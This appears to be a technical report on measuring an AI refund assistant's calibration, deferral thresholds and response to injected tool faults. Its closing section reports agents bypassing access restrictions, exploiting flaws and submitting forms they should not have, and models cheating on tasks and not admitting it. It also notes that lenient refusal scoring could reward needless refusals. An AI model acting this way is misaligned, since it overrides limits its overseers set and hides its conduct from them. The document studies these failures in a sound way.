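| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
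| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but Claude answered fewer questions correctly. Its confidence figures improved on a constant confidence figure by 44%, compared with 28% for Gemini. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, improved on a constant figure by about half. One person answering 200 questions can't establish how people in general compare with models.

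ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and says 25% each time. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, but since it was right much more often than a guesser, it still did better than a constant figure would have. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on both comparisons. Nearly all its figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on the questions about moving objects and quoted words.

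Differences of one or two points in ECE mean little here. A perfectly calibrated model that spread its 200 answers evenly over the ten groups would still have an average ECE of about 0.07 by chance. Real models bunch their answers, which lowers that figure, but the best models' scores may still be largely due to chance.

GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. It scored 0.121 at high effort, but the difference from the standard setting is within the variation between runs. Newer models weren't always better, since Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. The ranking is already out of date because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

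Some models refused questions, often because they wouldn't quote from a copyrighted book. GPT-5 Nano refused to answer 18.7% of them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which carries an average penalty of 0.1875, compared with 0.64 for a wrong answer with 80% confidence. This rule seems fair for a quiz, but it would let a supplier improve its assistant's score by having it refuse difficult requests.

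### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions, including science trivia, logic problems from law school admission tests and reading comprehension. Across all the sets, the models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic problems, where they were right 59% of the time, while nearly all of them were underconfident on the science and reading questions.

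Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty. To separate the two, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives the model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the true probability for every guess, so the test has none of the chance variation that comes from scoring single outcomes as right or wrong.

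| Margin allowed | Average confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Psychologists have found the same hard-easy effect in people. According to Michael and colleagues, it occurs because accuracy falls faster than confidence when questions get harder and rises faster than confidence when they get easier.

The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 3 hardly lowered its confidence as the questions got harder. Its ECE was 0.267, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.025. The two models' guesses were almost equally good, with average true probabilities of 53.0% and 53.8%. The five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models averaged an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

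Subtracting the overall 9-point gap from every confidence figure would still leave confidence about 16 points too high on LifeEval's hardest questions, and would push it even further below actual accuracy on the easiest ones. Platt scaling would suit this pattern better because it can lower the low figures and raise the high ones.

The study's exclusions somewhat weaken the results from the other sets. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a valid format, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe". LifeEval lost few questions this way, but the models may have seen the life tables in training.

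On ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions, the best models were underconfident, an exception to the hard-easy effect. They usually reported 25% confidence, apparently because they detected that they had no way of knowing the answer, but they were right far more often than that. A missing order number may similarly warn an assistant handling a refund request, but a misread policy clause gives no such warning.

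All of these results are for confidence that the model states in words, and a confidence figure obtained another way can give a very different ECE for the same model. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims. The model's ECE was 23.5 points with stated confidence and 12.9 points with a figure that combined token probabilities and the consistency of its explanations.

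### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

Some widely quoted figures on current models come from a test of factual knowledge that doesn't ask for confidence but lets a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the test. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

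The rates varied widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

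These results don't measure calibration. The refund assistant with 98%, 90% and 85% can produce almost any rate without changing any of its confidence figures, depending on which requests it hands over to staff.

| What the assistant hands over | Right | Wrong | Handed over | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Decisions at 85% | 825 | 75 | 100 | 43% |
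| Decisions at 85% and 90% | 570 | 30 | 400 | 7% |

The rate measures how often a system guesses instead of abstaining when it doesn't have the right answer. A system that never abstains gets 100% even if it is right 99% of the time, and one that always abstains gets 0%. The third-lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name.

A model's willingness to guess can also change while its knowledge barely does. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in the rate from 92% to 51%, with only a modest gain in accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an older example from SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and only 26% wrongly, because it declined the other 52%.

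Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It justified the penalty for wrong answers by arguing that tests without one encourage models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). With this score, a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated model that followed this rule would give some wrong answers, so the ideal hallucination rate isn't zero.

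The two measures can rank models differently. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. That implies it answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered only about 5% wrongly, but its net score is 54 because it answered fewer correctly.

Much of this may not apply to a refund assistant. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the questions as testing what a model can recall without search tools or documents. The assistant works from an order database and a written policy, so a low rate on this test is weak evidence that it will hand a request over when the database has no answer.

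## Deciding when the system should hand over instead of acting

The shop can use the confidence figure to make the assistant fail gracefully. It sets a deferral threshold, and the assistant passes any decision with confidence below that threshold to an employee before money moves. Some decisions the assistant would have got wrong then become handovers that employees can see.

The right threshold depends on two costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop €50 on average and a handover costs €6 of an employee's time. If a decision has probability p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p) × €50 on average. The assistant should act only if that is less than €6:

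(1 − p) × 50 < 6, so p > 1 − 6/50 = 0.88

Engineers call this Chow's rule, after Chow's pattern recognition paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that the rule assumes a handover is worse than a right decision but better than a wrong one.

The assistant's stated confidence is above 88% in two of its three confidence groups (98% and 90%), but its true success rate is above 88% in only one. The true rates for the three groups are 95%, 85% and 75%.

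| Policy | Acts on | Wrong | Cost of errors | Cost of handovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 1,000 | 100 | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Go by stated confidence | 900 | 75 | €3,750 | €600 | €4,350 |
| Go by true success rates | 600 | 30 | €1,500 | €2,400 | €3,900 |
| Hand over everything | 0 | 0 | €0 | €6,000 | €6,000 |

Miscalibration costs €450, the difference between the two middle rows. All of it comes from the 300 decisions marked 90%, which cost €2,250 in errors if the assistant acts and €1,800 if it hands them over.

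The other two groups are also overconfident, but this costs the shop nothing because their stated and true figures fall on the same side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 0.8, where it doesn't matter whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The shop should therefore check calibration most carefully near its own threshold. If a handover cost €4, the threshold would be 0.92 and the same miscalibrated figures would always lead to the right choice.

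Better discrimination would save more than better calibration. The earlier version that gave 97% confidence to 800 decisions and 62% to 200 would act on the 800, get 24 wrong and hand over the 200, at a total cost of €2,400.

The €50 is an average, and a single threshold treats all refunds alike. If a wrong payment costs the shop the amount of the refund, the threshold is 0.70 for a €20 refund and 0.99 for a €600 one. Software can compute the threshold for each request.

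### Error rate against the share of requests handled

Often nobody knows what an error or a handover costs. El-Yaniv and Wiener, according to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), objected to cost models for this reason and studied the trade-off directly. The tester tries every threshold and plots two quantities, which *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines for systems that defer to a person:

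coverage = requests the system acts on / all requests

risk = wrong decisions among those it acts on / requests it acts on

On the assistant's curve, risk rises from 5% at 60% coverage to 8.3% at 90% and 10% at full coverage. The version that reports either 97% or 62% confidence has only 3% risk at 80% coverage. The version that reports 90% confidence for every request has no useful curve, since any threshold makes it act on all requests or none.

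The curve depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so rescaling them doesn't change it. If the figures are calibrated, the shop can use them to estimate which point on the curve a threshold will give.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two common ways to choose a point. One fixes a maximum risk and looks for the highest coverage, and the other fixes a minimum coverage and looks for the lowest risk. The assistant acts on 600 requests when the maximum risk is 5%, and gets 8.3% of its decisions wrong when the minimum coverage is 90%.

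*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte that a system with error rate μ must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its inputs to reduce its risk to α, if the method assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed. For μ = 10% and α = 5%, the minimum is 5.3%, or 53 requests in 1,000. The assistant has to hand over 400 because its confidence figures separate right from wrong decisions poorly.

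### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

If the shop picks a threshold because it gave an acceptable error rate on its 1,000 past requests, that result may have been luck. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) points out that tuning of this kind gives no assurance about new data. Conformal methods correct for this by using cases with known answers, called calibration cases, to choose the threshold in a way that limits the chance of an error on the next case.

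*Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses a version called conformal risk control. For each candidate threshold, the tester counts the calibration cases on which the system would both act and be wrong. The tester then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the error limit. The added 1 treats the next case as an error, to be on the safe side. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 5%, acting on 900 requests gives 76/1,001, or 7.6%, which is too high. Acting on 600 gives 31/1,001, or 3.1%, so the assistant hands over everything marked 90% or lower. With only ten calibration cases, even zero errors would give 1/11, or 9%, and the assistant would have to hand over every request. A 5% limit needs at least 19 cases.

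The guarantee limits errors as a share of all requests, including those the assistant hands over. If an assistant acts on 100 of 1,000 requests and gets 40 of them wrong, its error rate by this count is 4%, although 40% of its own decisions are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) aims instead to limit the error rate among answered cases, which is what most buyers would expect a guarantee to do.

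The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, offered a stricter kind, which holds with a probability that the user chooses. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, their method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while the classifier handled almost 60% of the test images. (An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the classifier's five best guesses.)

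All these methods assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Formally, they assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration and future cases were equally likely to arrive in any order.

Suppose the shop calibrates in October, when 10% of its requests involve gift cards. As in the earlier example, the assistant reports 90% confidence on every request and is right on 95% of ordinary requests and 45% of gift-card requests. Its overall error rate is 10%, so a limit of 11% lets it act on every request. In January, gift cards make up 30% of requests, and the error rate doubles to 20% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 55%) even though the assistant hasn't changed. It still reports 90% confidence on every request, so the shop can't detect the increase from the confidence figures.

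Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar result with small open language models. Moon fitted a correction to the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the new questions and scored worse than if they had declined them all. When Moon swapped the two sets, the threshold was too cautious. The method wasn't conformal, but it relied on the same assumption.

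If the shop knows which kinds of request differ, it can calibrate a separate threshold for each. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) tested this on text classification in several languages. A single threshold missed the target in the harder languages and was stricter than necessary in the easier ones. Separate thresholds met the target in every language, but some languages then needed far more human review than others. Separate thresholds also can't help with a new kind of request, such as the concert tickets, until the shop has calibration cases for it.

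### Tests that reward guessing

A threshold is of little use if developers have trained the model never to express doubt. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that the usual tests encourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these benchmarks, a model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so abstaining is never the best choice. The tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so a model that guesses when unsure has an advantage over an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't.

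Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (Testers who copy the rule should note that the 2025 text misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) This is Chow's rule in different units: the shop's costs of €50 and €6 correspond to t = 0.88 and a penalty of about 7.3 points.

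In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. They ran it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. Under ordinary scoring with no stated penalty, the method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer would have had reason to reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models' scores moved in the same directions.

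The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the double-checking method, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

Training can make a language model more likely to say "I don't know", which is a series of tokens like any other answer. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) therefore seems to go too far in arguing that incentives can change a model's style but not its tendency to make things up, because the model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Abstention also depends to some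 extent on confidence, even without a stated rule. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, though that threshold is far too low for refunds.

Stating the threshold may also not work in practice. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models with the rule from Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Changing the threshold also had little effect on eight other open models, some with 32 billion parameters. A tester who looked only at the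 91% abstention rate would have wrongly concluded that the models were following the rule.

Moon then applied the threshold outside the model, using software to compare a corrected confidence figure with t. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This is a good reason for the shop to enforce its 0.88 threshold in ordinary code rather than in the assistant's instructions. Frontier models respond to stated penalties better than the small models Moon tested, but results from Kalai and colleagues suggest that they still guess too often when the penalty for errors is high.

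Some testers now penalise wrong answers, and *AA-Omniscience* cites the 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues in support of its net score. But a refund assistant using that score's 50% threshold would act at 51% confidence, at an expected cost of €24.50, to avoid a €6 handover. Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty suits every use and that real users rarely state a threshold.

### The employees who receive the handovers

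The cost calculation assumed that employees always have time and always decide correctly. If each handover takes ten minutes, 400 of them take about 67 hours. A shop with 20 hours of staff time can review 120, and the rest will wait or be reviewed in a hurry. The shop should rank the requests by expected saving and hand over the top 120, or hire more people. A customer who waits three weeks for a person to read the case might reasonably prefer a quick decision that is right 85% of the time.

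Employees may also approve too readily. Among the 400 requests marked 85% or 90%, the assistant's proposed decision is right in 330, so employees who see the proposal first will learn that clicking "approve" is usually fine. If they catch only half of the 70 wrong proposals, the shop pays for 65 errors and 400 handovers, a total of €5,650, which is more than the €5,000 it would pay if the assistant acted on everything. Employees have to catch more than 48 of the 70 before this policy saves money.

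The shop can measure the catch rate by adding some proposals it knows are wrong to the employees' queue. It can also hide the proposal until the employee has decided, though this takes more time per case.

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, and abstention recall, the share of cases needing abstention in which the system abstained. If a handover counts as justified when the assistant would have been wrong, the assistant's precision is 70 of 400, or 17.5%, and its recall is 70 of 100, or 70%. Low precision wastes staff time and probably makes careless approval more likely.

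A system can meet a limit on errors alone by handing over nearly everything, and *Pause and Reflect* notes that a system that always abstains satisfies the paper's guarantee. The shop's requirement must therefore limit both errors and handovers. With invented figures again, it could read: "Of the requests that the assistant decides itself, no more than 5% may be wrong. It shall decide at least 60% of all requests itself, and at least 30% of each kind listed in the annex." The last figure prevents the assistant from meeting the other two by handing over every gift-card case. Requests on which a tool fails need a separate rule, because the assistant should hand those over however confident it is.

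## Causing faults on purpose and grading the response

The shop can't learn much about tool failures from its 1,000 past requests, because the order database probably worked for nearly all of them. To see what the assistant does when a tool breaks, a tester has to break one deliberately, which engineers call fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

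Hardware engineers injected faults into processors and memory long before language models existed, and Netflix later wrote the Simian Army, a set of programs that deliberately caused failures in its running service. Agent developers were slow to adopt this practice. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies Netflix's approach to agents, compares itself with six earlier agent benchmarks. Five of them, including τ-bench, injected no faults, and the sixth did so only in part. A high score on one of those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about what an agent does when a tool fails.

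### Listing the faults

The tester starts with the faults that a sensible person would expect in service. For the refund assistant, the list could look like this.

| Fault | How the tester causes it | Best response available | A bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool timeout | The order database doesn't answer | Try again, then hand over | Refuse because "the return period has expired" |
| Malformed data | The order arrives without a delivery date | Find the date in the courier's records, or hand over | Make up a date |
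| Stale data | The database returns yesterday's copy, without this morning's refund | Notice the copy's date and ask again | Pay a second time |
| Missing permission | The payment tool rejects refunds above €200 | Hand over | Split the refund into smaller payments |
| Contradictory instructions | One policy page allows 30 days for returns, another 14 | Hand over and cite both pages | Pick one page and not mention the other |
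| Input outside the intended use | A customer asks for help with a customs claim | Decline and name someone who can help | Treat it as a refund |

The tester should write down the best response to each fault before the test. The assistant can recover from a short timeout but not from a lack of permission, so requiring it to "recover from 90% of faults" would push it towards the wrong behaviour in the fourth row. The assistant also needs some way to detect the fault. If yesterday's copy of the database has no date, the assistant can't tell it from today's, and the shop has to fix the database before it can count the failure against the assistant.

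Many tools fail without an error message, which makes the failure harder to notice than a timeout. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes "soft failures", in which a tool returns the standard success code with the text "Service under maintenance", and agents often take that text as the answer. *SilentProbe* (2026) gives a worse example from a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. Four searches differed only in the spelling and format of two search terms, and the service marked all of them as successful. One used a job-title synonym that the service didn't recognise, and the service returned zero people instead of an error. Two others gave the company size in the wrong format, so the service ignored that condition and returned the same 160,884 records both times, most of them for people at companies of the wrong size. Even a careful reader who would question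 the empty result might accept the wrong records, because the list is long and plausible.

The tester can imitate this by making the order database ignore the date in a search. The shop can also add a check that detects such failures while the assistant is in use. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) proposes one for searches that return a count. Suppose a customer has 14 orders and the assistant asks how many are from the last 30 days. The software around the assistant then sends two more searches, one for the customer's older orders and one for all their orders. If the tool works, the recent and older orders add up to the total, for example 3 + 11 = 14. If the tool ignores the date, all three searches return 14, so the recent and older orders add up to 28 instead of 14.

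A failed check of this kind proves that the tool didn't answer the question as sent. However, the tool can misread the question and still pass. For example, if it misread "30 days" as "30 weeks", the two parts would still add up.

The same work also uses checks that software learns from examples of good results. It estimates a check's false alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of good examples on which the check held, so the estimate is 10% for 8 examples and 1% for 98. When a check learned from few examples fails, the agent still sees the data, with a warning. That seems sensible for a refund, since blocking one result in ten would soon overwhelm the staff with handovers.

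### Choosing the rate and the point

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) has one of the clearest procedures for injecting faults. It covers seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, malformed output, stale context and contradictory evidence. At every step where the agent uses a tool, software injects a fault with a fixed probability between 0 and 0.5. Seeds determine where the faults occur, so another tester can repeat the schedule, and the systems being compared use the same seeds. The paper has a separate test for wrong but plausible outputs, because they cause no error that ordinary software would detect.

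The chance of a fault during a task depends on both the fault rate per step and the number of steps. If the refund assistant uses four tools in a case (order database, policy, payment and order record), a 10% rate per step gives a 34% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.9⁴), and a 30% rate gives 76%. An assistant that skips the order lookup encounters fewer faults, so it can look more robust than one that does the job properly.

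A pass-or-fail test works better when every trial causes one chosen fault at one chosen step. Random faults are more useful for finding combinations that nobody thought of, such as a timeout followed by stale data.

The tester also has to decide how long each fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults. A second attempt is the right response if the database comes back after two seconds, but if it stays down, twenty more attempts only waste the customer's time. An assistant that simply retries three times would do well on transient faults but might still write a false refusal after the third attempt fails, so the test needs both transient and permanent faults.

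Every faulty run needs a matching run without the fault, because the assistant gets about 10% of ordinary requests wrong anyway. The tester must also confirm that the fault reached the assistant. *SSCBench* (2026) is concerned with this general problem, whether fault-injection tests are valid evidence at all. If the assistant never opened the order database in a trial, cutting off the database tested nothing, and the tester should report that trial separately instead of counting it as a pass. (Never opening the database is a defect too, but a different one.)

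### Recording what the assistant did

To grade a response, the tester needs the log of tool calls that the shop keeps for replaying decisions, and copies of the order, payment and stock records from before and after the run.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much a check of the answer alone can miss. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent to extract values from datasheets. They ran it twice for each of 25 claims, once without its tools for navigating the document and once without its tools for cross-checking, and then set the final value to a correct one. All 50 runs therefore had a correct answer and a defective process. Scoring the answers caught none of them, while a program that checked which tools the agent had used caught all 50, with no false alarms in 207 runs.

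The perfect result is less impressive than it looks because, as the researchers acknowledge, the program checked for exactly the tools they had removed. An agent that used all its tools on the wrong datasheet would have passed. Still, the test is a good model for the shop, because an assistant that refuses a refund without opening the order may be right by luck, and only the log shows that it skipped that step.

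Asking the assistant what it did can't replace a log. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Five grades

The tester can then give each run one of five grades, from best to worst. Here the order database times out.

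| Grade | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recovers | Tries again, gets the order and makes the right decision |
| 2 | Stops and reports | Pays nothing, tells the customer that the case is open and passes it to an employee |
| 3 | Continues with reduced function and says so | Explains the returns policy, but states that it can't check this order |
| 4 | Fails silently | Refuses the refund and closes the case |
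| 5 | Causes new harm while trying to finish | Pays from another customer's order |

The gap between grades 3 and 4 matters most, because from grade 4 down nobody knows that anything went wrong. The order of grades 2 and 3 depends on whether stopping is harmless, as does the choice between fail-safe and fail-operational designs. Stopping is usually harmless for refunds, but a driverless car in fast traffic may be safer if it continues at reduced speed, and in that case the two grades should be swapped.

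If several grades fit, the run gets the worst one. For example, an assistant that pays twice gets a 5 even if it then reports the double payment honestly. Grade 1 requires the assistant to reach the correct final decision by permitted means and leave the records in order.

Software can assign most grades if the assistant must end each case with a status of "completed", "open" or "failed". If the status is "completed" but the records are wrong, the case is a silent failure or worse. The text of the letter is harder to grade. A sentence such as "We were unable to confirm your order" could mean that the case is open or that the shop has refused the refund, so two graders may reasonably disagree. Two employees should grade a sample independently, and if they often disagree, the definitions need revising.

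Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both people and language models can be unreliable judges of whether an agent cheated. The benchmark therefore plants shortcuts that software can detect when an agent takes one. The shop could do the same for grade 5 by leaving a second, clearly forbidden payment tool within the assistant's reach during the missing-permission test. Graders would then not have to interpret the assistant's motives, because any call to that tool in the log is a grade 5.

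The results should be reported as five separate counts, one for each grade, not averaged. An assistant that recovers in half of its runs and causes new harm in the other half has an average grade of 3, the same as one that always continues with reduced function and says so.

### Half-completed refunds

Suppose an assistant handles a refund by sending the money, marking the order as refunded and recording in the stock system that the item is due back. A fault can leave each change done or not done, which gives eight possible end states. Only two are consistent, those with all three changes done or none. The tester checks whether the records match either of these and treats the other six states as partial effects.

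To produce partial effects, the tester needs to inject faults between steps as well as before the first one. The tester should give the payment tool two versions of the same timeout: one in which the payment request never arrives and no money moves, and one in which the bank pays but its confirmation gets lost. The assistant sees the same error in both cases. If it retries without checking, it acts correctly in the first case but pays twice in the second. If it assumes that the payment went through, the customer in the first case gets nothing. The safe response is to ask the bank for the payment's status, and to hand the task over if the bank doesn't answer.

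Programmers often prevent double payments by making a tool idempotent, so that repeating a request has no further effect. The shop attaches a unique number to each refund, and the payment tool ignores a number it has already paid. This is useful, but *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents' tool actions, states the method's limit in its title. The customer gets the money only once, but the order may still lack its "refunded" mark, and the stock system may still not expect the item.

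Partial results can also cause harm in later steps. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, points out that an explicit error stops the work, whereas later steps can still use a partial result. It proposes passing each tool's known limitations along with the data through to the final output. For the shop, a note such as "stock system not updated" should stay with the case until someone deals with it.

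To test whether partial effects can be undone, the tester can give an employee only the assistant's log after each run that ended in a partial state and ask them to restore the records. The tester can easily measure the share of cases the employee restores and how many minutes it takes. Employees can correct an order mark in seconds, but they may not be able to recover a bank transfer, and they can't unsend a letter. A partial effect fits grade 2 if the assistant reports it and an employee can undo it. If the assistant doesn't report it, it is a silent failure. If nobody can undo it and it costs someone money, it is new harm.

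The shop can make undoing less necessary by changing the sequence of steps so that the assistant marks an order "refund started" before it sends the money. If the assistant crashes between the two steps, the next employee to open the case sees the mark and knows to check with the bank before paying.

### Why the accuracy ratio misleads

Testers usually summarize a fault test with a single ratio, which is simpler than five grades. They divide accuracy under faults by normal accuracy and count a result near 1 as robust. Two more invented assistants, C and D, both have a normal accuracy of 90%. The tester gives each assistant 1,000 requests, with a fault in each.

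| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Completes correctly | 800 | 850 |
| Reports that it failed | 200 | 0 |
| Falsely reports success | 0 | 150 |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Cost to the shop | €1,200 | €7,500 |

D scores better on the ratio, but with the earlier costs of €6 for a handover and €50 for a wrong decision, it costs more than six times as much. It would be cheaper only if a false success cost the shop less than €8.

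The ratio can be high even when an assistant does no work. If 80% of the shop's past customers deserved their refund, an assistant that refunds everyone whenever the database is down scores 80% under faults and gets a ratio of 0.89, the same as C. The ratio also doesn't show whether an assistant performs poorly without faults. One that falls from 50% to 47% gets 0.94, the same as D.

The ratio measures how much useful work survives a fault, which matters to a shop that has no staff to take handovers. But it should be reported alongside the rate of silent failures and new harm, never in place of it. To estimate how often these outcomes will occur in service, the shop multiplies their rate by how often the fault occurs. If the database fails on 2% of live requests and D then falsely reports success 15% of the time, the shop can expect 3 silent failures in every 1,000 requests.

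The largest of the recent fault tests with published numbers has the same limitation. Iannillo and Owotogbe built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and causes faults on a repeatable schedule. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. They tested OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in three agent programs under three fault conditions. They ran each combination 75 times, for a total of 1,350 runs. Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a ratio of 0.40.

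The larger model kept no larger a share of its normal score than the smaller one. Iannillo and Owotogbe conclude that, for these two models, greater size doesn't improve fault tolerance. This is a useful warning to teams that hope to solve the problem by renting a bigger model, but two models from one family, both well behind the best of late 2026, can't show whether size helps in general.

The 60% fall may also be less serious than it sounds. Most of the injected faults were permanent, and no agent can complete a task that depends on a tool that never comes back. An agent that stopped and reported each such fault would deserve a grade of 2 but would presumably still get a low score for completion. The larger model's completion rate of 91.1% under faults is more worrying, because many runs apparently ended with a poor result, and neither figure measures how often the agent reported it. Rabanser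 and colleagues at Princeton also injected faults into agents, as part of a wider set of reliability tests.

### Agents that press on

Developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent that is good at getting past obstacles may also get past those put there deliberately. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described such cases from the company's own tests and daily work. Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and found ways around access restrictions and the limits of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the known cases minimal and the conduct much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed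 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

On the five-grade scale, several of these cases look like the worst response to the missing-permission fault. Their small impact doesn't improve the grade much, because an agent that submits a real form to finish a task can't reliably know that the consequences will be minor.

Individual cases can't show how common the behaviour is, but the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives rates. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). These are some of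 the 20 models tested.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
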